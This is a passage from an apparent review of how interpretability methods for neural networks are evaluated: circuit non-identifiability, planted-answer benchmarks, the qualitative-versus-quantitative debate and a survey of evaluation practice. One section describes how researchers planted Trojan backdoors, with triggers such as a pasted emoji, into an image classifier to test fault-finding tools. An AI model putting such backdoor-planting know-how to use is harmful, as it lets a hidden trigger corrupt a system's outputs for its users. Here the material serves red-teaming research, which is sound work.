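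Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They borrowed the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR.

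They first did what circuit researchers do, which is to find a subnetwork and then interpret it. They tried every possible subnetwork, deleted everything else, and measured how often its answers differed from those of the full network:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[S(x) = g(x)\big]$$

Here X is the set of test inputs, S(x) is the subnetwork's answer, g(x) is the full network's answer, and 𝟙 equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. They found 85 subnetworks with zero error. For each one, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its values and those of the neurons feeding it. They found an average of 535.8 valid readings per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

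Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that carry out its steps. The standard test for a match is an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm is recipe 1, and the claim is that a certain neuron stores the answer to "at least one on?". For the inputs 0, 0 that answer is "no". Replacing it with the "yes" from the inputs 0, 1 changes the recipe's output from 0 to 1. If the claim is right, replacing the neuron's value for 0, 0 with its value for 0, 1 should change the network's output in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could carry out and tested two of them. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

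The numbers grew quickly when they repeated the experiment with many networks of different sizes, each trained on one logic gate.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from subnetworks | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had exactly one valid interpretation of a subnetwork. Fewer than 2% had exactly one match when the search started from algorithms.

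These counts overstate the disagreement in one way, because two subnetworks that differ by one connection count as two explanations. They are too low in other ways, because Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser subnetworks in this experiment and never considered a gate spread over several neurons. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, then levelled off at about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either, and the researchers doubt that anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it has one more component.

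In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, researchers could enumerate subnetworks only in the last few layers. They found 3,209 that performed the task, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Someone who wants to predict or steer a network can use any explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian accounts of mechanics make the same predictions from different underlying quantities. But a measure of progress has to rank explanations, and a test that gives thousands of incompatible explanations a perfect score can't show which is closest to the truth.

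### Disjoint groups of neurons in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that problems in toy networks may not appear in large ones, but they think it is up to others to show why the problems would disappear. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problems in ordinary language models, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire's researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group would have the same effect.

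Yavuz used three smaller models with about one to two billion weights. He wrote 20 two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar, and kept those that a model could answer. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

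Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so he tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, eight in another and seven in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Two researchers studying the same case could each have published a different subset as the group responsible.

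Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13). But Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the results, so this is only a hint. He also identified the separate subsets from the model's scores for the two answers and did not check the text it would write. The study has one author, covers small models, and examines groups of neurons rather than whole circuits. It still suggests the ambiguity is not confined to toy networks. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all of them sparse and faithful.

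### Planting the answer in images

The remaining option is to build a network whose reasoning is known in advance and test whether an interpretability method can recover it. Freiesleben and König don't list this as a solution, though several groups had already tried it by 2023.

Kim and colleagues planted the answer in the training data. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 × 64 pixels with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. The researchers label the images by a rule and train a network on them. They then test it on new images of each kind, to check that its answers depend on the objects in the rule and not on the others. They used seven rules, including these four:

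| Rule | What a correct map highlights when all three objects are present |
|---|---|
| Answer 1 if the large box is present | Large box |
| Answer 0 for the letter A and 1 for B | Letter |
| Answer 1 if both boxes are present | Both boxes |
| If the small box is present, the large box decides; if not, the letter decides | Both boxes |

To score a map, the researchers add up the share of its total brightness that falls on the correct objects:

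$$\text{focus} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} a_p}{\sum_{p} a_p}$$

Here a_p is the importance that the map gives to pixel p, and R is the region the correct objects cover. A map that puts 40% of its importance on the correct box, 35% on the letter and 25% on the background scores 0.4. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, because the map then gives more importance to the correct objects than to everything else combined.

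When the rule involved one object, most of the ten leading saliency methods did reasonably well on average. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not, although the plain gradient had passed the randomization tests. Only one method, a variant of DeepLIFT, succeeded on every relevant kind of image for both single-object rules. All methods did worse on rules that involved several objects, and only one method, on one of those rules, succeeded on every kind of image. The maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule was, so a user could not have inferred the rule from them.

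SMERF's answer key is correct about which objects matter, but it covers nothing else. The last two rules in the table have the same correct map for an image with all three objects, so even a perfect map of that image could not show which of them the network follows. The key also doesn't specify how the network computes the rule, which is what circuit researchers want to know.

### Planting a Trojan

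In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults called Trojans, four of each of three types, in a full-size network. A Trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. To plant them, the researchers further trained a ResNet50 that recognises the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using photographs of which a small fraction had a trigger and a false label. For most of the Trojans, the fraction was one in 3,000. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

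| Type | Example trigger | Wrong answer | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the photograph | Bullfrog | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | The photograph redrawn to look like elephant skin | Ice cream | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the scene | Cicada | 30.8–42.8% |

The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods under generous conditions, using photographs that already contained a pasted trigger. A good map should highlight the trigger, so they measured the correlation between each map and the area the trigger covered. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

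Casper and colleagues then tested seven methods that generate images from scratch to provoke a given answer from the network, including the feature visualizations that neuron researchers use. These methods do not need a photograph of the trigger. The researchers measured how much the images helped people identify the trigger. The methods did better than the saliency methods despite using less information, though Casper and colleagues saw much room for improvement. Images designed to fool the network with recognisable features did best on average.

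This comes close to what Freiesleben and König asked for, since it has a purpose (finding faults) and a known right answer. Casper and colleagues do not call it a "perfect or sufficient" measure. Networks tend to learn Trojans particularly strongly, so a method that finds them may miss an ordinary fault. The fork is perhaps the most realistic of the examples, but it fooled the network less than a third of the time. When a method fails to find it, part of the reason may be that the network did not fully learn the rule.

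### Compiling a circuit

Circuit researchers needed a network in which they knew every step. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces such networks without training by turning human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on one character at a time become MLPs, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads.

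One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "xacx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The tool traces the program's steps, works out the values each step can take, translates each step into an MLP or an attention head, assigns those to layers, and fills in the weights. In the finished model, an MLP marks each character as "x" or not, and a later head averages the marks up to the current position. Two other layers do nothing, but the model includes them because a transformer has to alternate between attention and MLPs.

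These models are exact but very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and internal values are zero, and each variable has its own space, so no neuron has to serve several features at once. A search method that worked well on them might depend on those zeros.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* tries to fix this by training networks to follow known programs. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. The researchers first decide which parts of the network should carry out which steps of the program. During training, they make interchange interventions in both the program and the network, and penalise the network when the two outputs differ.

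An earlier version of this method did nothing about the parts that have no assigned step. Those parts could do some of the work, and the network would then contain a different circuit from the planned one. *InterpBench* therefore adds another penalty:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s)\big)$$

Here b and s are two inputs, y_b is the right answer for b, and V is a part outside the planned circuit. The researchers run the network M on b but give V the value it has on s. If the answer changes, V affects it, and the penalty discourages that. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example.

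They then ran five search methods on these 16 models and scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC, the program from Conmy and colleagues, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns through training which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Knowing the true connections let the researchers separate these two methods, which had looked about equally good when scored against circuits found by hand. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

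### When the answer key depends on the test

Even a compiled model does not have one true circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with the "x" program, which they call X-Proportion. Without its idle layers, the model has an input, one MLP, one attention head and an output. One connection runs directly from the input to the head, which uses it only to get each character's position so that it can average over the characters so far.

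Suppose a researcher tests this connection by replacing its values on "xacx" with those from "aaxb". The characters differ, but the positions are still first, second, third and fourth. The head uses only the positions, so the output does not change and the connection seems unnecessary. If the researcher instead replaces the values with zeros, the position information is lost, the head can no longer select which characters to average, and the connection turns out to be essential.

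| Connection | What the model uses it for | In the circuit with values from another input? | In the circuit with zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | The characters | Yes | Yes |
| MLP to head | Which characters are "x" | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | The position of each character | No | Yes |
| Head to output | The proportion | Yes | Yes |

Conmy and colleagues had used this model as a test with a known answer. Their key included the connection from the input to the head, which is correct when values are replaced with zeros. The three search methods they tested instead used values from another input, or estimated the effect of doing so, and therefore left the connection out and lost points. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match this kind of replacement and adapted two of the methods to judge single connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered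 the circuit perfectly.

Both keys are right, but for different definitions of the task. The connection belongs in the circuit if working out the positions is part of the task, but not if the positions are part of the background. Knowing every line of the program doesn't settle which definition to use. Miller and colleagues therefore warn that overlap with a "ground truth" can mislead when the key and the search method use different ablations.

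*InterpBench* has a similar weakness. Its researchers trained the models by swapping in values from other inputs. When they tested the planted circuits by replacing values with averages, only the parts inside the circuits had an effect. When they replaced values with zeros, some parts outside the circuits did too. They say the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, or zeros may be an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe. The "x" program suggests another possibility, that those outside parts supply something constant that the model needs.

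Yavuz found the same pattern in a trained language model. He asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons with a large effect. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions also made almost no difference, because those values hardly changed between questions. Zeroing therefore suggests that the neurons help the model answer, while swapping in values from other questions gives no sign that they carry anything about a particular capital.

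### From planted models to natural ones

Planted answers are useful as a measure of progress only if the methods that find them also work on networks that nobody designed. *InterpBench* claims only to offer a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on its simple models will not give faithful results on the largest language models. Kim and colleagues similarly treat a SMERF score as roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well a method works in practice. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell, and on the worst kinds of image every method was far below the threshold even for single-object rules.

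On this view, failure on a planted model carries over to ordinary models and success does not, but failure may not always carry over either. *InterpBench* reports that its models had very small derivatives, possibly because they were trained until they passed every swap. Plain EAP and Subnetwork Probing both rely on derivatives, so the benchmark may have penalised them for a side effect of the planting. EAP-IG also relies on derivatives and did well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, plain EAP's low score is weaker evidence against using it on an ordinary language model than it first appears.

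There is some evidence that the planted models are realistic. On one task, a planted model's weights were distributed much more like a normally trained model's than a compiled model's were. The researchers also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model for 11 tasks, disabled the parts it rejected and measured the accuracy that remained. The planted models' results correlated more closely with the normally trained models' results than the compiled models' did. But the normally trained models in these comparisons were also tiny networks that did a single task. The model with the planted indirect object circuit does only that task and has 6 layers with 4 heads each, far fewer than GPT-2 small. The planted models also have too few features to test sparse autoencoders.

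Checking directly whether methods rank the same on planted models as on large, naturally trained ones would require an answer key for the large models, which nobody has. Researchers can only compare planted scores with other imperfect scores. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that nothing guarantees findings from small models apply to larger and more advanced ones. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems and described its standards as "still evolving". It proposes judging a mechanistic claim on five dimensions together instead of by a single score.

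## Whether a young field should measure first

Planted answers let researchers score their methods, but only once they have decided what they want an explanation to do. Casper and colleagues planted Trojans because they wanted methods that find faults, while *InterpBench* uses planted circuits to evaluate methods that recover a network's steps. Interpretability researchers as a whole never agreed on which of these or other aims their work should serve.

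### Disagreement about the goal

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) and Zachary Lipton (2018) tried to sort out the field's definitions and aims. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a lack of consensus and rigour prompted both papers.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) connected the disagreement with researchers' disciplines. People trained in deep learning often wanted a benchmark of how effective a method is, while people trained in human-computer interaction often wanted user studies of whether an explanation helps anyone. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of a natural science. They proposed treating a network somewhat like an organism in biology and making claims about it that an experiment could prove false. They thought researchers more often checked whether a method was useful than whether it taught them something true, perhaps because it is so hard to say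 anything reliably true about a whole network.

A method can pass one of these standards and fail another. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures. In 2020 Alqaraawi and colleagues found that such maps helped people only a little in predicting a network's output for new images. A method with an excellent deletion score could easily fail such a study. Someone who wants to help users would then drop the method, but it might still be reasonable to keep it for finding which pixels drive the output.

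The goals can even contradict each other. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that a saliency method should produce the same maps for any two networks that always give the same outputs. This makes sense if a map is meant to show how the output depends on the input. But the two recipes for XOR agree on every input, so a method that follows this rule has to explain them identically. A circuit researcher who wants to know which recipe the network uses would consider that method useless. No single score can reward a method both for treating the two networks alike and for telling them apart.

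### Two communities and one word

By 2024 researchers did not even agree on the name of their work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguished four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability".

| Meaning | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms linking input to output through the network's internal values |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals |
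| Narrow cultural | Any work from the community that grew up around the term |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models |

If a language researcher from outside that community found that one attention head usually attends to the subject of a sentence, but never intervened on the head, the work would be mechanistic in the two broad senses but not in the two narrow ones.

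Some researchers use an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. It would exclude one of the best-known findings in the field, the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These attention heads help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. A complete causal path would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another. Under the broad definition, the result is complete without these explanations.

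The cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" come from a split between two groups. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, were analysing neural language models by 2016 and held their first workshop on this in 2018. Chris Olah coined the term for work on image networks that he and others at OpenAI began publishing in 2020. He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to doubt. The work moved to language models in 2021. It attracted newcomers from outside NLP, many of whom worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many NLP researchers didn't know their community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and their history partly reflects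 its grievances, though they also credit the newer community with the field's popularity.

This split made a common standard less likely, because what one group learned about bad measurements did not reliably reach the other. NLP researchers had often used probes, small programs trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal values. An accurate probe suggested that the network represented the property. But when researchers added controls, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random values than from trained ones. Later probes had stricter designs. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas posted that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many criticisms of probes, such as the lack of causal evidence, also apply to newer tools, including sparse autoencoders.

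### The case for looking first

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), the Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn argued that the field was too young to settle on a score quickly. They did not object to measurement where it was appropriate, but they wanted qualitative results, such as a striking picture of a neuron's weights, to count as findings in their own right. They expected trustworthy metrics to develop from such results.

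One argument against measuring first is that a single number can hide differences in the data. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, but when plotted, one is a loose cloud around a sloping line and another is a smooth curve. People in a mature field know which numbers are safe to rely on and where they mislead, but interpretability researchers don't. The 87% reported for the indirect object circuit was an average that hid wide variation between individual sentences.

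Olah and Jermyn also objected that in some interpretability papers, researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it carefully, with line plots and error bars. This care doesn't address the weak point, which is whether the metric tracks the property at all. They compared the practice to what Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, work that has the outward form of science without its substance.

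Their example came from their own team, and the February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) has the details. Training keeps most of a sparse autoencoder's features at zero by adding a penalty for active ones. The usual penalty, called L1, grows in proportion to a feature's strength x, so it pushes strong features down as hard as weak ones. As a result the strengths come out too small. The researchers believed that this shrinkage partly explained why their autoencoders preserved less of the model's performance than they had hoped, so they tried a penalty that levels off:

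$$\text{L1 penalty} = A\,x, \qquad \text{tanh penalty} = \frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

A and B are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises almost linearly near zero and then flattens out at 1. The slope of the penalty determines how hard it pushes a feature toward zero. If A and B are both 1, the slope of the L1 penalty is 1 at every strength, while the slope of the tanh penalty is 0.99 at a strength of 0.1 and only 0.01 at a strength of 3. The tanh penalty therefore pushes barely active features toward zero and has little effect on strong ones.

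The team judged the result by two numbers. L0 counts how many features are active at a time, and loss recovered shows how much of the model's performance remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's own values. Autoencoders with the tanh penalty offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers then looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They eventually traced the problem to features that were active far too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time. Varying both constants and adjusting the autoencoder's design did not fix it, and they set the idea aside.

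This is good evidence for Olah and Jermyn's main point, since two sensible numbers improved while the property the researchers cared about got worse. But once the researchers had found the fault by inspection, they could describe it well with a third number, how often each feature is active, and other groups could check for it without reading examples. The team gave no figure for how much harder the features were to interpret, so nobody could compare the loss of interpretability with that in another autoencoder.

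Anthropic's researchers continued to use both qualitative and quantitative evidence. On their Transformer Circuits Thread, they wrote that inspecting features remains important because an autoencoder's training loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are. Five months after Olah and Jermyn's essay, the August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note by three researchers on tests of how interpretable such features are.

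### Unknown hypotheses and striking structure

Olah and Jermyn also argue that measurements help researchers choose among known theories, but that in a young field nobody knows what all the candidates are. A physicist can design an experiment to distinguish general relativity from a particular rival theory, and one measurement is enough because there are only a few serious candidates. A physicist in the 1800s who tried to explain the Sun's energy would not have thought of nuclear physics, and no statistic for choosing among the known explanations would have suggested it.

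*Zoom In* describes neurons in an image network that respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons puzzled Olah and colleagues at first, but the researchers now think they help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. Network Dissection would have missed these neurons unless its list of concepts had happened to include the pattern.

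To judge whether a qualitative result is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. When Robert Hooke published drawings of cells in the 1660s, he needed no error bars, because no fault in a microscope would produce anything so orderly. It would not have mattered if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out.

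Their example from neural networks is a family of neurons that detect curves. When plotted, the positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation form a curve, which rotates with the orientation of the detectors. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for these neurons. In one, they set a network's weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original neurons. This work is rigorous and falsifiable, but it produces no result that a reader could rank against one from a paper on another network.

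The signal of structure counts only if the pattern did not come from some other source, and that can be hard to establish by looking. In the BERT study, readers found patterns in random directions about as often as in single neurons, largely because of how sentences cluster within each collection. Olah and Jermyn's rule excludes such cases, since it tells researchers to consider every possible source, but Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered this source by running a control and counting.

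### The case for testing what one sees

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos worried that researchers too readily trusted the field's many striking pictures. They listed work by Olah and colleagues among the studies whose claims rested solely on visualisations or other qualitative evidence, which seems unfair to the work on curve detectors.

A vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture reflects it. Researchers also choose which pictures to show, and they may see in them what they already believed. No one can look at enough examples, from enough models and training runs, to establish a general claim. Leavitt and Morcos therefore advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

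Leavitt and Morcos's main evidence that intuition had produced illusory progress came from research on saliency maps and single neurons. Many saliency methods emphasise edges, and people also find edges important, so the maps tend to look right whatever the network is doing. Researchers found faults in existing methods and designed better ones, and others then found serious faults in those. Leavitt and Morcos took this as a sign of how much replication matters. It also shows why the lack of a common score mattered, since each method could look like an advance on the last while nobody could measure how far the whole series had come.

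"Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research" (2020) recommends starting with a hypothesis that could fail. Its example of a bad hypothesis is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, because nobody could say what evidence would count against it. The hypothesis that such neurons exist is a little better, but finding them would show very little. A stronger version predicts that deleting neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, by an amount that depends on how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative, that the network relies on curve directions spread over many neurons. In that case, deleting those directions should do more harm than deleting single neurons.

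Leavitt and Morcos accepted that not every method can be quantified, but warned that a hypothesis nobody can quantify may also be impossible to refute. Simple measurements can be enough. They pointed out that Adebayo and colleagues reached most of their conclusions about saliency maps with just randomization and a rank correlation.

Leavitt and Morcos wanted each study to verify its own claims. This advice works best when researchers already have a hypothesis worth testing, and Olah and Jermyn argued that they often don't. It also would not have produced a comparable measure, because the studies would not share a test. A careful experiment on curve neurons in one network might measure a drop in accuracy on round objects, while another on sentiment neurons in a language model might measure a drop in a different kind of accuracy. Both hypotheses would be better supported, but a reader still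 couldn't tell which paper had explained more.

In practice the two sides had a lot in common. Leavitt and Morcos called intuition an indispensable first step, and Olah and Jermyn admitted that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Both distrusted saliency maps judged by eye. Olah and Jermyn noted that some maps look highly structured mainly because the original photograph is, so researchers need another argument or experiment before trusting them. *Zoom In* presented falsifiability as an advantage of circuits, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. The remaining dispute was about how much weight to give a finding before anyone has quantified it.

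In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Leavitt and Morcos's standard to more recent methods. They say that studies that intervene on a network offer more testable hypotheses than heatmaps did, but think many still fall short of the standard. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. In one case they cite, a feature linked to a model's refusals was found with chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text.

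### Does the field have a paradigm?

Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on interpretability being at an early stage, which they describe in terms from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm, in this sense, is a shared set of theories, methods, and standards for what counts as a contribution. Once researchers in a preparadigmatic field settle on a paradigm, they use it to solve puzzles, in a period Kuhn called normal science. Results that the paradigm can't explain accumulate until the field reaches a crisis, and a new paradigm may then replace the old one.

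In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that Kuhn's account of preparadigmatic fields felt eerily familiar, because interpretability researchers had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. They quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that the field even had "the right definitions".

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. The ideas that a network represents things and that one representation can be spread over many neurons came from there, as did many of the methods. Neuroscientists had looked for the stimuli that excite a single brain cell since at least 1959, and had burned or cooled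 parts of the brain to see what stopped working, much as researchers now ablate parts of a network. The standards were similar too. Finding a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a human brain counted as a contribution in 2005, as did finding a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller ones that he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained any interpretable structure, so demonstrating some was a contribution. That wave reached a crisis over neurons with several meanings. The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition and then sparse autoencoders. By 2025 it had anomalies of its own. Small dictionaries missed features, larger ones split them into pieces, attempts to use the features for practical tasks gave mixed results, and nobody had a satisfactory definition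 of a feature. Sharkey thought a new crisis had begun, and he tentatively suggested that the next wave might come from breaking down a network's weights instead of its internal values, an approach his own team was developing.

Sharkey conceded that the question was subjective and that mechanistic interpretability, seen as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience, "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic". Adam Shai, commenting on the post, suspected that people who use the term often mean only that the field has no good paradigm yet. He asked whether the argument went beyond semantics and whether it should change what anyone works on. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it should. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what people should instead call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter.

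The weaker claim, that the field has frameworks but no good ones, is harder to dismiss. Much of the second wave assumes that networks represent features as directions. If a researcher fails to find a direction for some concept, the data may have been poor, the network may not represent that concept, or the assumption may be wrong. These explanations are difficult to tell apart without an independent definition of a feature. Such a framework can organise a lot of research but give little help in deciding what a score should count.

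### When measures should appear

If the field is preparadigmatic, comparable measures should arrive late. Biologists had to recognise cells before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research, and Olah and Jermyn expect interpretability to follow a similar course. We should also expect measures introduced too early to fall out of use when researchers change their minds about what to count. Network Dissection fits this reasonably well. In 2017 it introduced one rule for counting interpretable neurons in many networks, but superposition later became a reason to doubt that neurons were the right thing to count.

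On Sharkey's account, the first wave lacked measures for a different reason. The field had standards, but they rewarded showing that structure existed, which doesn't require a common score. Measures would then appear within a wave, once many groups were trying to fix the same tool and could use the same numbers. This happened to some extent with sparse autoencoders, where shrinkage prompted many proposed fixes. During a crisis those numbers would carry less weight, because researchers would no longer trust the tool they describe.

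Leavitt and Morcos's argument implies that the field did not need to wait before testing its claims. Randomization and rank correlation were available long before 2018, so on this view researchers could have checked saliency maps much earlier but didn't. This explains why verification came late better than it explains why the field lacked shared scores, since a researcher can verify a claim without anyone else using the same test.

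Interpretability research suggests that a field can measure some things before it agrees on basic concepts. Sharkey still listed the definition of a feature as an open problem in June 2025, yet researchers had been able to score circuit-finding methods on *InterpBench* since 2024. They can check a method's answer against a planted circuit without defining a feature. It is harder to rank two dictionaries of features without a definition.

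## What publication rewarded

One suggested reason that researchers didn't test saliency maps sooner is that they had little to gain. If a few convincing pictures were enough to publish a new method, a careful comparison took extra time and might make the method look bad. Several groups have counted how papers on explainable AI evaluated their methods, but claims about what reviewers reward rest much more on the impressions of people in the field than on data.

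### How 312 papers evaluated their methods

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 312 introduced a new method.

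| Evaluation in the 312 papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Anecdotal examples only | 33% |
| Some quantitative test | 58% |
| A user study | 22% |

The last two rows overlap, since a paper can report both. Anecdotal evidence means a few examples that look right, such as a heatmap that highlights the dog in a photo, and the researchers may have picked them from many. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the intended application, and these studies appeared in about 5% of all the papers.

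So most papers did report a number. To see what the numbers measured, Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. Correctness, their name for faithfulness, is whether an explanation is true of the network. Coherence is how well it fits what people already believe, which makes it close to plausibility. Output-completeness is how much of the model's output it accounts for. Seventy-three papers, about 40% of those with a quantitative test, measured a single property, often coherence, and most of the rest measured only a few more. Coherence and output-completeness were measured most often, ahead of correctness, so a paper could easily report a number without testing whether its explanation was true of the network.

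Papers that ran the same kind of test could report the results using different measures. About 30 of the 361 papers tested an explanation by deleting or adding features in the order of importance it gave them. Some reported the average change in the model's log-odds (its confidence on a logarithmic scale). Others reported the area under the curve, the steepness of the curve, or the number of features they had to change before the model gave a different answer. Only five papers used the weight-randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018.

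Between 2016 and 2020 the share of papers that relied on examples alone fell, the share with a quantitative test rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing one became much more common in 2019 and 2020, though there were only 49 in the whole period. Nauta and colleagues conclude that the field was maturing. Their own trend supports this, but comparisons with earlier surveys are weaker evidence. Adadi and Berrada found in 2018 that only 5% of papers evaluated their method and quantified the result, and Nunes and Jannach found that 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Much of the jump to 58% may come from the choice of conferences. Even among the twelve conferences, about half the papers at the more applied ones relied on examples alone, compared with 20 to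 30% at the more theoretical ones.

The 33% may also overstate the neglect a little. The reviewers read each paper's main text but skipped the appendices, where some researchers may have put their numbers. Some papers argued that their models were simple enough to understand directly, or offered mathematical proofs. The title search would have missed *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, whose title contains none of the search words. The survey also ends before most of the circuit studies. *Position* (2026) covers mechanistic interpretability, but it audits the causal claims of only ten papers, far too few to show a trend.

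### How many papers tested explanations on people

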